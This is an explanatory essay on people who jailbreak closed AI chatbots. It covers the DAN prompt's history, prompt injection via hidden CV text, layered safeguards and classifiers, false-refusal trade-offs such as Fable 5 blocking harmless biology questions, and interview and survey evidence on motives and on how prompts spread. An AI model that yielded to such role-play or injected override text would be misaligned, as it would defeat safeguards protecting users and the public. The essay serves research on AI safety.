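# Public jailbreaking of closed AI chatbots: why people do it, the case for open access, and the effects on safety

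## What a jailbreak is and how closed chatbots are guarded

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to produce output that its safeguards are meant to block. The best-known targets are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. These chatbots are closed, meaning that people can use them only through the owner's service. They run on large language models, which are programs that continue a text by predicting the next word or piece of a word. Their owners try to stop them from giving certain kinds of answers, such as instructions for making weapons or malicious software. Since late 2022, people with no special training have found prompts that get past those limits, and many have posted them for others to copy.

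NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes the jailbreak as a "direct prompting attack" in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The attacker is an ordinary user who only needs to be able to send the system text. NIST defines a jailbreak by the intent to get around a restriction, regardless of the output. A prompt that gets a chatbot to swear and one that gets it to explain a nerve agent are therefore both jailbreaks, so the number of jailbreaks is a poor measure of danger.

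### From phones to "Do Anything Now"

The term "jailbreak" predates chatbots and may come from Unix computers, where an administrator could confine a user to one part of the file system, a "jail", and some users found ways out. iPhone owners later used it for removing Apple's restrictions, mostly to install software that Apple had not approved. In early 2023 Vice described users trying to jailbreak ChatGPT as one would an iPhone. Unlike iPhone owners, who alter a device they own, users who jailbreak a closed chatbot change nothing on the company's machines, and the company can change its safeguards overnight.

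OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within a month, according to Science News Explores' *‘Jailbreaks’ bring out the evil side of chatbots*, someone had posted a long plain-English prompt on Reddit that made the chatbot play a character called "DAN", short for "Do Anything Now". The prompt's author was a 22-year-old college student who gave only the name Walker to The Washington Post for *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023). He said in Getahun's *Breaking ChatGPT* (2023) that he had spent about an hour and a half testing the prompt. As DAN, the chatbot blamed the CIA for the killing of President Kennedy and offered "complex and multifaceted" thoughts on Hitler.

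Some users found within days that the prompt no longer worked. They reworded it until it worked again and numbered the new versions, and DAN 5.0 went viral in February 2023. Walker and others suspected that OpenAI was closing the gaps they had found. The company declined to comment to The Washington Post, so the evidence for deliberate patching in those first weeks comes from users' own observations.

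### Three things people confuse with jailbreaking

People most often confuse jailbreaking with "prompt injection", as the programmer Willison (2024) complained in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. The user writes the offending text in a jailbreak, whereas a prompt injection usually comes from an outsider who hides instructions in material the model will read on the user's behalf. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate has hidden text in a CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application. This harms the recruiter, who has done nothing wrong. NIST uses the term more broadly, calling it "direct" prompt injection when the user writes the instructions and "indirect" when an outsider does.

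Jailbreaks differ from attacks on ordinary software in a way that explains why nobody has simply fixed them. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, uses SQL injection as the comparison. In that attack, someone types database commands into, say, a web form, and the database carries them out. Programmers prevent this by passing the typed text to the database through a separate channel, so the database never treats it as a command. A language model has no separate channel. It receives instructions and data as one run of text, from which it predicts what comes next, and David C doubts that anyone will ever fix this weakness completely.

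His argument is about prompt injection. Jailbreaks are, if anything, harder to prevent, because the user's text is supposed to be an instruction. Even if the system could perfectly separate instructions from data, it would still have to decide whether to follow each instruction.

The last practice related to jailbreaking is removing the safeguards from an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A person trains the model further until it no longer refuses, which NIST calls "fine-tuning circumvention". This requires no clever wording. It also avoids the owner's outer defences, since a model on a private computer has no company filter and no account that the company could close.

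### The layers between a request and an answer

The owner of a closed model can put several barriers in a row. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this as "defense in depth", where each barrier lets some attempts through but the hope is that few get through all of them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists much the same barriers for the Astra model.

The first layer of protection is refusal training, which changes the model itself. A developer first trains a model on a huge body of text, from which it picks up some harmful knowledge. The developer then trains it on example answers written by people, and afterwards rewards it for answers that people rate highly, including polite refusals of dangerous requests. This makes the model less likely to share the harmful knowledge but usually does not remove it. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5%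 of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves about one request in twelve for the other layers to handle.

Companies also guard chatbots with classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) distinguished such "external" safeguards from those built into the model. Anthropic's design of early 2025 used one classifier for the request and another for the answer. The second saw only the answer, and an answer in coded language can look harmless without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with a classifier that reads the request and answer together and keeps checking while the model writes.

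Reading every exchange this closely takes a lot of computation, so Cunningham and colleagues split the work into two stages. A simpler check looks at all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate one. In one version, about a tenth of exchanges went on to the second stage. The first stage refuses nothing, so it can flag harmless exchanges without annoying users. In the final version, it is a simple calculation on internal signals that the model already produces. The whole system used less than a fortieth of the computation needed by the single classifier that read every exchange in full.

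A weaker model answers many of the requests blocked on Anthropic's Fable models, the company's most capable models available to the general public. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

The remaining layers work more slowly. Companies review past usage for patterns that a single exchange does not show, such as one person approaching the same forbidden subject from many sides. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes how automated tools flag an account or a conversation, trained staff judge it in context, and the company can withdraw access. OpenAI may also ban the same person's other accounts and try to stop new ones. Its rules forbid attempts to get around the safeguards, so a user can break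 the rules without obtaining anything harmful. Short of a ban, OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of risky requests from accounts it rates as higher-risk.

Review and bans are useful against people who need many attempts or who come back, but they cannot take back an answer a user has already received.

### Why the boundary is never exact

Developers train a chatbot on examples of requests to accept and requests to refuse, rather than writing a complete rule for what it may answer. Training fits a boundary between the two kinds of request. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes this boundary as an approximation that better data can make more accurate but not perfect. The examples cover only some of the endless ways people can word a request.

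NIST describes two general weaknesses that hand-written jailbreaks exploit. The first is that safety training covers a far narrower range of inputs than a model learns to understand, so the model can understand some requests that are unlike anything it has learned to refuse. The second is that the model has learned both to follow instructions and to decline some of them, and a prompt can bring these two aims into conflict. DAN exploits this second weakness, since playing a character on request is part of what makes a chatbot useful.

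Some requests would be hard to judge even for a classifier that interpreted text perfectly, because the text often lacks the information that separates a harmless request from a harmful one. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples from medicine: scientists must grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on the toxic parts of snake venom. The problem is sharper in computer security, where a hired tester and a criminal may ask for exactly the same break-in tool. Anthropic writes that the difference in such cases lies in who is doing the work and with what authorisation, which a classifier generally cannot detect.

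Anthropic sorts security requests for Fable 5 into four classes. It aims to block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", such as writing code that exploits a flaw, even though professionals do this every day. It allows many "low-risk dual use" requests but also blocks a large fraction of them. It aims to allow benign work, such as debugging. Anthropic thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully proof against jailbreaks.

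### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

If some jailbreaks will always exist, it matters how much each one unblocks. A universal jailbreak is a single method that unblocks a wide range of forbidden requests, while a narrow one unblocks only one or a few specific behaviours. According to CNAS, DAN was universal because users could attach almost any question to it, including ones about hacking, weapons or sex.

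A jailbreak's breadth matters because serious harm tends to take many steps. Someone who wants to build a weapon has dozens of questions. With narrow jailbreaks, they must find a new way past the safeguards for most of them, leaving failed attempts that the company can notice. A universal jailbreak has to be found only once and can then be shared.

Researchers define a "universal" jailbreak differently. CNAS means one that works on many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields, while Cunningham and colleagues mean one that consistently works on most of the target questions within one field. Their testers had eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the researchers rated an attack as high-risk if it drew answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. A company can therefore truthfully report that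 it knows of no universal jailbreak while outsiders have methods that unlock a good deal of restricted content.

Anthropic adds a milder category, the minor jailbreak, which bypasses safeguards only for requests that were probably harmless. The safeguards block some of these requests by design.

### The safety margin and false refusals

Because the boundary between harmful and harmless requests is inexact, a company has to choose whether to block too much or too little. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls the safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. This causes false refusals, in which the classifiers block harmless requests, and calculations about these are easy to get wrong.

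A hypothetical chatbot service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. It therefore stops 990 harmful requests and misses 10, but also blocks 19,980 of the 999,000 harmless ones. About 95% of the blocked requests are harmless, even though the classifier is right about 98% of the time, because harmless requests so outnumber harmful ones that blocking 2% of them produces most of the blocks.

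The table sets this case beside two others, equally invented.

| Classifier | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, wrongly blocks 2% | 990 | 10 | 19,980 | 95% |
| Wider margin: catches 99.9%, wrongly blocks 5% | 999 | 1 | 49,950 | 98% |
| Sharper classifier: catches 99%, wrongly blocks 0.05% | 990 | 10 | about 500 | 34% |

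The wider margin stops nine more harmful requests but blocks 29,970 more harmless ones, or 3,330 for each harmful request stopped. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the nine requests are for. It looks absurd if they are for scam emails, but many people would accept it if they are for steps towards making a pathogen.

Real services have sat at very different points on this scale. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) measured Anthropic's first system on 5,000 conversations from ordinary users and found that it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The 2026 system flagged 0.05% of live traffic in a trial. Fable 5, launched in June 2026, had a much larger margin. Anthropic estimated at launch that the safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, as quoted in *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. The figures are not directly comparable,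 because a session can hold many requests and Fable's safeguards cover more subjects, but users noticed the stricter safeguards. The day after the launch, a reporter typed "What is protein?" and the system handed the question to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56% with the safeguards on.

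Anthropic chose to launch Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, reasoning that the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months. In August 2026 it rewrote the rules from which the biology classifier learns, describing harmless uses in detail, and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, this cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%, while the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. OpenAI likewise reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. Better training removes false refusals caused by an imprecise classifier, but not those that a company chooses to accept. After the August change, for example, Anthropic still sent questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable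 for professional biology research.

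## Why people do it: interviews and a population survey

Most people who try to get past a chatbot's safeguards say they are curious, find it fun, or want an answer that the chatbot has refused to give. Some also want to prove that the safeguards are weak, and a few do it for a living. Most of the evidence comes from long interviews with 28 enthusiasts in the weeks after ChatGPT's release and a 2024 survey of regular chatbot users in Britain.

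### The first enthusiasts

For *Summon a demon and bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025) interviewed 28 people by video call in December 2022 and January 2023, when the DAN prompt was at most a few weeks old. They started with the people most active in online discussions and demonstrations of jailbreaking, and asked each to suggest others. The group included professors, software engineers, a game designer, an artist, someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm, and professional "red teamers", who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Eight of the 28 had doctorates, and two had stopped at high school. The researchers approached twelve people who were not men, but only four agreed to take part.

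The interviews lasted 57 minutes on average. The interviewers explained the aims of the study only at the end. They asked people to share their screens and describe what they were doing as they attacked a chatbot, because they had learned from the first interview that concrete examples made for a better conversation.

Inie and colleagues used grounded theory, a method that builds an explanation from interviews instead of testing one drawn up beforehand. They attached short labels to transcript passages, such as "motivation: curiosity" or "metaphor: guard". Two of the researchers labelled three interviews together, then invited one of the three interviewees to join the analysis because they valued his knowledge of the social side of the subject. The three of them divided up ten more interviews and labelled another two together to check that they used the labels consistently. The first author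 labelled the last 13. The team sorted the resulting 265 labels, which covered more than 2,000 passages, into 16 groups and then condensed these into an account of what the activity is, why people do it and how.

Using an interviewee as an analyst has a drawback, because he belonged to the community whose motives he was helping to classify. The two original authors had already labelled three interviews, including his, so he was not the first to interpret his own words. He may still have swayed the team towards the community's view of itself.

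The study does not show how common each motive is among jailbreakers in general. The researchers wanted to find the range of reasons, and they stopped recruiting when new interviews added little to it. They mostly avoid numbers even for their own 28 participants, but they define the words they use instead: "most" means more than 14 people, "many" or "several" means 7 to 13, "some" means 4 to 6 and "few" means 2 or 3. More than half of the group therefore attacked chatbots simply for fun, while between a quarter and a half were also worried about harm from the technology. That order may partly reflect the recruiting, since the people who post most about a hobby probably enjoy it more than others do.

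### What they had in common

The participants had no agreed name for what they did. Six called it "prompt engineering", four called it "red teaming" and only two called it "jailbreaking". Others preferred "alchemy" or "spellcasting". Inie and colleagues chose "red teaming" and described it using five features.

The activity was limit-seeking, meaning that people tried to get a model to do what its creators did not want. They wrote the prompts themselves rather than using programs to generate attacks. Few belonged to a formal team, but they worked together, borrowing one another's ideas in group chats and on Twitter and taking care to credit whoever had thought of a trick first. One participant compared it to improvised theatre, in which everyone keeps reworking the same idea.

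The fourth feature was what the researchers call an "alchemist mindset". Nobody could explain why one wording worked and another failed, so people tried different combinations and watched what happened. One participant said that talking of spells and demons was useful because it reminded him how little he understood and kept him from believing his own hype about the models.

The last feature, non-malicious intent, is the hardest to interpret. No participant expressed interest in doing harm or breaking the law, but the researchers acknowledge that people were unlikely to admit to crimes in an interview. They also define red teaming as including good intent and open sharing, which excludes anyone who secretly jailbreaks chatbots to commit fraud. The lack of malice they found therefore partly reflects whom they studied and how they defined the subject.

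One small detail in the paper suggests that participants cared how they came across. One spoke of wanting to "subjugate" AI agents but later in the interview asked the researchers not to put his name on that remark, and they withheld even his participant number.

### Curiosity, play and defiance

Participants often attacked chatbots out of curiosity, without a plan. One described wondering whether a chatbot would do a particular thing, then falling into "a sort of a trance state" of trial and error for an hour or two. Most of the hobbyists said they spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack.

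Many of the attacks were games with a fixed goal. Players tried to get a chatbot to explain how to raise the dead, prescribe human flesh as a cure for a disease, or describe how to turn the world into paper clips, a reference to a thought experiment about an AI that causes disaster by pursuing a trivial goal. One man set these games as challenges for friends and family. Some players also enjoyed surprising responses. When the man who set the challenges couldn't get a fight scene, he asked for a story in which Tom Bombadil, from *The Lord of the Rings*, and the Marvel character Drax discuss their feelings, and he found the result funnier than a fight.

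In these games the forbidden answer is only proof that the player has won. Players who ask how to raise the dead do not plan to do it, and most who ask for a methamphetamine recipe, another of the games, probably do not plan to make the drug. The company that receives the request cannot tell these players from people who do, and a correct recipe is just as useful to someone who wants to make the drug.

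In *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023), Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington, described the same pleasure. He said getting a blocked answer was "like you just unlocked that next level". Albert had set up a website where people could post jailbreak prompts and vote on them. His more practical reason was that he thought a jailbroken ChatGPT wrote better imitations of Ernest Hemingway. Jenna Burrell, research director at the non-profit Data & Society, placed him in a tradition that goes back at least to the 1950s, when hobbyists learned to manipulate the telephone system. She called most of what she saw "playful hacker behavior" and thought jailbreaks gave people a sense of control over a new technology.

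Albert's account closely matches the interviews, but it may not be independent of them, because Albert could be one of the 28 anonymous participants. The active community was small, and one participant put it at "maybe at most like a dozen people on Twitter".

Some people are drawn to jailbreaking because it is forbidden. The best-known jailbreaker, Pliny the Prompter (later Pliny the Liberator), posted a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-4o within hours of its release in May 2024. Pliny told VentureBeat (2024), "I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something," and described a new jailbreak as "a personal victory" over the researchers and resources on the other side. The interviews from 2022 and 2023 show a similar attitude. Inie and colleagues report that interviewees' most frequent metaphor by far was a fortress with walls, guards and back doors. They also observed that hobbyists often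 wanted to make the model obey, whereas professionals looked for ways it fails.

When a company strengthens its chatbot's defences, people who want a particular answer may give up because it is too much trouble to get, but those who enjoy beating defences may find the chatbot a more attractive target.

### Showing that the companies are not in control

Many participants said they were also worried about the technology. The bluntest of them disliked hearing Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, talk as though the company had its systems under control. He feared that more powerful AI could kill everyone and wanted people to see that the safeguards fail immediately against "a clever opponent".

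He cared about whether a developer who tries to stop an AI from doing something can succeed, and did not much care what the chatbot said once its safeguards had failed. He thought a racist answer mattered little in itself, because people "are either going to be racist or not racist". On this reasoning, a silly forbidden answer demonstrates a failure as well as a dangerous one does, as long as the company had clearly tried to prevent it. The demonstration also has to be public to change anyone's mind.

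Other participants had narrower worries. One had been shown a website that wrote and illustrated children's stories on request. He explained how an attacker could slip instructions into the request, and the person who had shown him the site tried it and got pictures of beheadings. He thought developers needed to hear about such attacks because, without a fix, they should not build some applications at all. Another hoped to help establish good practice in a field that had very little of it. The harms participants mentioned most often were misinformation, automated hacking and attacks on systems that take instructions in ordinary language. Several doubted that rude or offensive output, which drew most of the press attention, was the most serious problem.

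Pliny also claims a public purpose. In 2024 Pliny hoped that jailbreaks would convince people that content filters are "relatively fruitless endeavors" and that it would be better to remove them. Pliny argued that removing them would support freedom of information, allow useful work that the filters blocked, such as medical and financial analysis, and lower the chance of future conflict between humans and sentient AI. The man who feared Altman's confidence saw a broken safeguard as a reason to worry about building stronger systems, while Pliny sees it as a reason to stop restricting existing ones. A successful jailbreak is consistent with both views, since it shows only that a particular safeguard failed.

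By December 2025 Pliny was describing jailbreaking as a mission of "liberation". The hosts' notes to Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, a podcast episode with Pliny and a collaborator called John V, describe a group of 28 hackers that insists on openness and has no interest in work whose data it cannot publish. According to the notes, the pair had turned down jobs for large companies, and Pliny did not take part in a $30,000 Anthropic bounty after a dispute that included a demand for open data. Refusing money is better evidence of conviction than a statement in an interview. Pliny did do contract work in 2024, including red teaming, so the objection seems to be to secrecy rather than to pay. Pliny's reputation also depends on publishing, so self-interest as well as principle favors openness.

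People find it easier to admit to concern than to a taste for mischief, and in an interview they may overstate how much concern motivated them at the time. Most of those who expressed concern also said they were having fun. Whether their publicity does any good, including as a check on the power of a few AI companies, is a separate question from whether they sincerely intend it to.

### Work, attention and the personal cost

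Some participants attacked chatbots as part of their jobs, and others hoped to. One man said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this." Another, who worked on language technology, felt he had to understand the new models quickly if he wanted to keep working in the field.

Many also mentioned attention from other people. One asked ChatGPT to rewrite the rap song "Baby Got Back" in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*, and about 100,000 people saw the result. A former improvisational comedian said that posting the outputs and answering the replies was part of the play. Albert's newsletter on prompts had several thousand followers within about two months, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, shared one of his posts.

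Publishing jailbreaks brought most participants approval and did them no social harm. Only one of the 28 recalled any negative response to his posts, when someone once told him that publicising jailbreaks was turning them into a craze. This was the man who wanted to expose OpenAI's lack of control.

Jailbreaking could also be distressing. One participant was testing a chatbot that played a counsellor and told it about some of his problems, "nothing crazy". It told him that he should probably kill himself. He had not been goading it. Inie and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that someone who spends twenty turns goading a model into saying something toxic will probably not be very shocked when it does. People who test chatbots for a living may also meet such material far more often than hobbyists do. The interviews contain only scattered remarks on the subject and do not show how many jailbreakers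 find the work distressing or for how long.

### How many ordinary users try it

Enthusiasts are a small part of the public. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) measured how many ordinary users do something similar. In June and July 2024, the researchers screened 3,270 British adults through Prolific, a service that pays people to answer questionnaires. The sample closely matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. They invited the roughly 36% who used a chatbot at least once a week to the main survey, then removed anyone who failed an attention check, answered implausibly fast or turned out not to use chatbots, which left 906 people.

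The researchers avoided the word "jailbroken" in their questions because many people would not have used it. They first asked whether a chatbot had ever intentionally refused a request. They then asked those who said yes whether they had ever tried to make it produce something it had at first refused. Of the 906, 114 had tried once and 117 had tried several times, 231 in all.

The paper describes this result both as "a fourth" of users and as 28%. Both figures are right. The first is the share of all 906 people in the final sample, and the second is the share of the 834 whose answers the authors counted on the question about refusals. The authors do not calculate the share among only the people who had met a refusal.

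| Group | People in the group | Share who had tried to get past a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| All weekly users in the final sample | 906 | 25% |
| Users counted on the question about refusals | 834 | 28% |
| Users who had met at least one refusal | 351 | 66% |

Most users had never tried to get past a refusal, but most of them had never met one. Of the 351 who had, two in three tried to get past it (last row). Stricter safeguards might therefore lead more people to try, although the survey cannot establish this. People who like testing limits also run into more refusals, so the 351 were probably more inclined to try than other users.

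If 36% of British adults used a chatbot every week and a quarter of them had tried to get past a refusal, then roughly 9% of all British adults had tried, not counting those who used chatbots less often.

All of these numbers depend on Grosse and Ebert's very broad definition of jailbreaking, which covers any attempt to overcome a system's built-in limits, whether or not it worked. Someone who rephrased a question or explained that they were a nurse counts the same as someone who pasted in DAN. Some of the reported refusals may not have been refusals, since 47 people said they had noticed one because the chatbot gave an error. Grosse and Ebert wonder whether "exploring a new technology" would describe most of this behaviour better than "jailbreaking".

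The survey's questions could miss some of the people who use jailbreaks most successfully. A user who opened every conversation with a ready-made jailbreak might never have seen a refusal, and so would have answered no to the first question and never reached the second.

### Three motives, almost equally common

The 231 people could choose more than one reason. Entertainment was a reason for 121 of them, exploring the chatbot's abilities and limits for 129, and getting specific information for 120, so each applied to a little over half of the group. The paper's percentages are lower, between 13% and 14%, because they are shares of all 906 users.

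Grosse and Ebert's first draft of the questionnaire listed two motives. They added exploring boundaries, which became the most popular answer, after volunteers who tested the questions suggested it. Respondents could write in other motives, but that took more effort than choosing a listed one, and only two did. Concern about safety, the third main motive in the interviews, was not listed, so the results don't indicate how common it is.

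The paper's breakdown of how many reasons each person gave contains a mistake. It lists 191 people with one reason, 65 with two and 38 with all three, which adds up to 294, but only 231 people had tried jailbreaking. The totals match if 126 people gave one reason and the remaining two are those who wrote in their own. On that reading, about 45% of those who had tried it had more than one of the three listed motives. This fits the interviews, in which people moved easily from play to curiosity to a practical aim.

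The survey and the interviews differ most in how often people wanted the information itself. The enthusiasts in the interviews usually valued a forbidden answer as proof that they had succeeded. In the general population, wanting the answer was at least one reason for about half of those who had tried jailbreaking. This difference is to be expected from how each study found its participants, because someone who gets past a refusal just to finish a task has little reason to post about it.

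Men were about twice as likely as women to have tried to jailbreak a chatbot: 168 of 520 men had, and 60 of 380 women. The gap is too large to be due to chance. People who rated themselves as good with chatbots also tried more often. However, a statistical model that combined gender, age, skill and other traits could not predict who would try.

Inie and colleagues suggested that the people they interviewed were mostly men because men report more interest in tinkering with technology. The survey slightly supports this. Among the women who had tried jailbreaking, 33 did it to get information and 21 for entertainment, whereas information was the least common reason among men. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

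The survey also dates from mid-2024. Chatbots have since gained many more users and much stricter classifiers, and the number of refusals and the reasons for them have changed.

### Fiction, sex and refusals that seem wrong

"To obtain desired information" covers very different people. Some may resemble the two respondents who wrote in their own reasons, both of whom were getting round what they saw as a false refusal. One was writing a book and needed a gory scene. The other felt that the chatbot had misread the request and that "I was doing nothing wrong".

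Experts jailbreak chatbots too. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Metz that he had used a jailbreak to get ChatGPT to predict the winner of a college basketball tournament after it resisted. It wrongly picked Gonzaga University. The jailbreak that Pliny posted for GPT-4o in 2024 got the model to write explicit song lyrics and try to diagnose patients from X-ray images. A worried patient who wants an amateur reading of an X-ray is hardly an attacker, though a company may have good reasons to block the request.

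The clearest evidence on fiction and sexual content comes from services where people chat with invented characters. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,468 character descriptions from Character.AI, where users create and share such characters, and 2,078 posts from Reddit forums that its users visit. Many users wanted romantic or sexual roleplay with plots like those of romance novels, and others wanted to write long adventure stories with the chatbot. Both groups complained that filters cut off replies halfway through or at the climax of a scene. They also found the filters inconsistent, since the same characters could still say degrading things about people's gender or disabilities. Some users asked how to get round the filters, including one who replied to a successful attempt with "Wow that is amazing, how did you get it past the filter?", and others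 shared methods they had tested.

Users of the same service also had the opposite complaint, that characters turned sexual unprompted. Removing the filters would please users who objected to them but make this problem worse. Americans could open an account at 13 when the researchers collected their data, and frequent mentions of classes and homework suggested that many users were young. Some of the people trying to get around the sexual-content filter may therefore have been minors, and it was right to block them. The company has since announced that it will limit accounts to adults.

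Some users frustrated by filters switch to another chatbot instead of jailbreaking. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) quotes one who found Character.AI's filter so annoying that they "looked for chatbots with no filters." *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, found that people who complained of tightened filters often asked for or recommended services with looser rules. One of them reported that a character who had been willing to have sex the month before could no longer even accept a kiss on the neck. Switching is easier than finding a jailbreak that may soon stop working. So fewer people jailbreak chatbots for sexual content than want such content, and those who stay probably value something else about the service, such as a character they have spent months with.

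The share of jailbreaking that is done for sexual purposes is unknown. Grosse and Ebert did not ask about it, and a person who wanted an erotic story could have ticked any of their three motives. *Me and My Bot* (2026) offers an indirect check. In Reddit communities for users of AI companions, sexual roleplay was the main topic of less than 8% of the posts about relationships with chatbots. Companionship and romance each accounted for roughly six times as many. The true share of sexual use could be much higher, because some of these forums ban explicit material, people may keep quiet about sex in public, and the researchers gave each post only one topic, so a post about companionship that also mentioned erotic roleplay counted as companionship. The posts are also about AI companions in general, and only a few of the people who wrote them may ever have tried to break a filter.

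### People who want to do harm

Neither the interviews nor the survey provides much evidence about criminals. The interviewees were proud enough of their jailbreaks to publish them. The survey was anonymous, which helps, but it had no question that would identify a harmful purpose. A fraudster writing a scam email and a novelist writing a murder scene would both have answered that they wanted information.

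Even a survey that asked directly and got honest answers would need to be far larger to reliably include the few people who mean serious harm. Suppose that one in every thousand people who try to get past a refusal means to do serious harm. A random sample of 231 people who try would have about a 79% chance of including none of this minority, but a million would include about a thousand. They could matter more than everyone else combined and still hardly show up in a study of typical motives.

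The motives of the people who invent jailbreaks are also a poor guide to how the jailbreaks are later used. A prompt that a student writes for fun and posts for others to admire works equally well for a reader who intends harm. The man who heard that he was turning jailbreaks into a craze faced this objection, and his good intentions do not answer it.

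## How methods are found and shared: community records, chat logs and a user experiment

In 2023, people who wanted to jailbreak ChatGPT could copy someone else's prompt instead of inventing one. Researchers have used public posts and logs of real conversations to trace how those prompts spread, and have watched newcomers try to find their own methods. Most of this evidence dates from December 2022 to spring 2024, and newer models have since replaced the ones studied.

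### Finding a method without training

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, tested whether people could invent a jailbreak themselves. They recruited 92 people (50 men and 42 women) through social media and word of mouth. Nearly two-thirds were aged 18 to 25, nobody was over 45, and all had used ChatGPT before. Each person rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. The researchers balanced the sample so that half gave themselves 5 or less ("novices") and half 6 or more ("experts"). The "experts" were people who claimed to know a fair amount, and few participants rated themselves 8 or above.

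The participants had to get GPT-3.5, then a widely available ChatGPT model, to help write a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible. The researchers took the idea from the first known arrest for making fake news with ChatGPT. They explained what a jailbreak was but showed no examples. Participants could try as often as they liked and stop at any time, and each received a $15 gift card. Half of the novices and half of the experts could also use ChatGPT to help write their prompts. Annotators scored the replies from 0 for a refusal to 3 for a detailed answer.

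Yu and colleagues conclude that people often succeeded "regardless of their expertise", but they give no overall success rate, and their results show that expertise helped. Experts more often reached a best score of 2 or 3 and tended to succeed more times, while some novices got only refusals.

Novices and experts also used different methods. Of the 46 novices, 39 started by typing in the forbidden request, as did 11 of the 46 experts, and GPT-3.5 refused every time. Many novices then made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions. When those failed too, they had to be more inventive. Most experts imitated published jailbreaks, sometimes down to the names of the characters. Novices had less to imitate, and their prompts were more varied. Some claimed that the request was meant to keep somebody safe, a type of excuse the researchers had not seen in prompts posted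 online. Everyone who tried this excuse got at least one detailed answer.

Persistence probably mattered a great deal. The participants made at least 766 failed attempts, an average of more than eight each. They faced no penalty for failing, whereas on a real service so many refusals might get an account flagged. Having ChatGPT's help made no statistically significant difference to people's best scores, though with 46 people in each group the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

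The task was also fairly easy. A fake news story is close to fiction, which chatbots write all the time, and any fluent version will do. Instructions for a weapon have to be correct, and a novice may not be able to tell whether they are. The experiment shows that beginners could get past a 2023 model's refusal, but it doesn't show that they could get anything they wanted.

### From one post to many copies

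Shen and colleagues compiled the fullest record of what people did with such discoveries. They collected prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six servers on the chat platform Discord, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. They identified jailbreaks mostly by users' own labels. For example, they included posts tagged "Jailbreak" and everything that looked like a prompt on the forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak. Of the 15,140 prompts they found, 1,405 were jailbreaks.

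Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 632 did so only once. Another 28 kept refining and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, posting about 250 prompts in total, an average of nine each. The most active, on Discord, posted 36 over 250 days, and its user quickly adapted their methods from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard. Even if a company had managed to remove all 28 accounts, it would still have faced hundreds of occasional contributors.

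Shen and colleagues also report 131 "jailbreak communities", which are groups of similar prompts, not of people. They counted the single-character edits needed to turn each prompt into each of the others, linked the pairs that were similar enough, and used a standard algorithm to find clusters among the links. About nine in ten clusters contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small clusters involved two accounts and lasted 42 days. The 11 larger ones involved an average of 24 accounts and seven sources, and lasted an average of 208 days.

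The researchers suggest that people pass on the prompts that work and forget the rest. Their own tests give this plausible explanation only weak support. GPT-3.5 answered 69% of the time with prompts from the large clusters and 64% of the time with a sample of 129 prompts from the small clusters. Something else, perhaps a memorable name or an early start, must explain much of why some prompts spread so much further.

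The largest clusters included the most famous jailbreak, DAN, a character whose name stands for "Do Anything Now". In Shen and colleagues' data, the basic DAN prompt first appears on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other forums and Discord about a month later. Walker had posted the original in December 2022, so even this large collection missed its first appearance. Garbage Day's *Redditors Created A System For Threatening ChatGPT* described how the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit had become "one big crowdsourced project" for getting the chatbot to misbehave.

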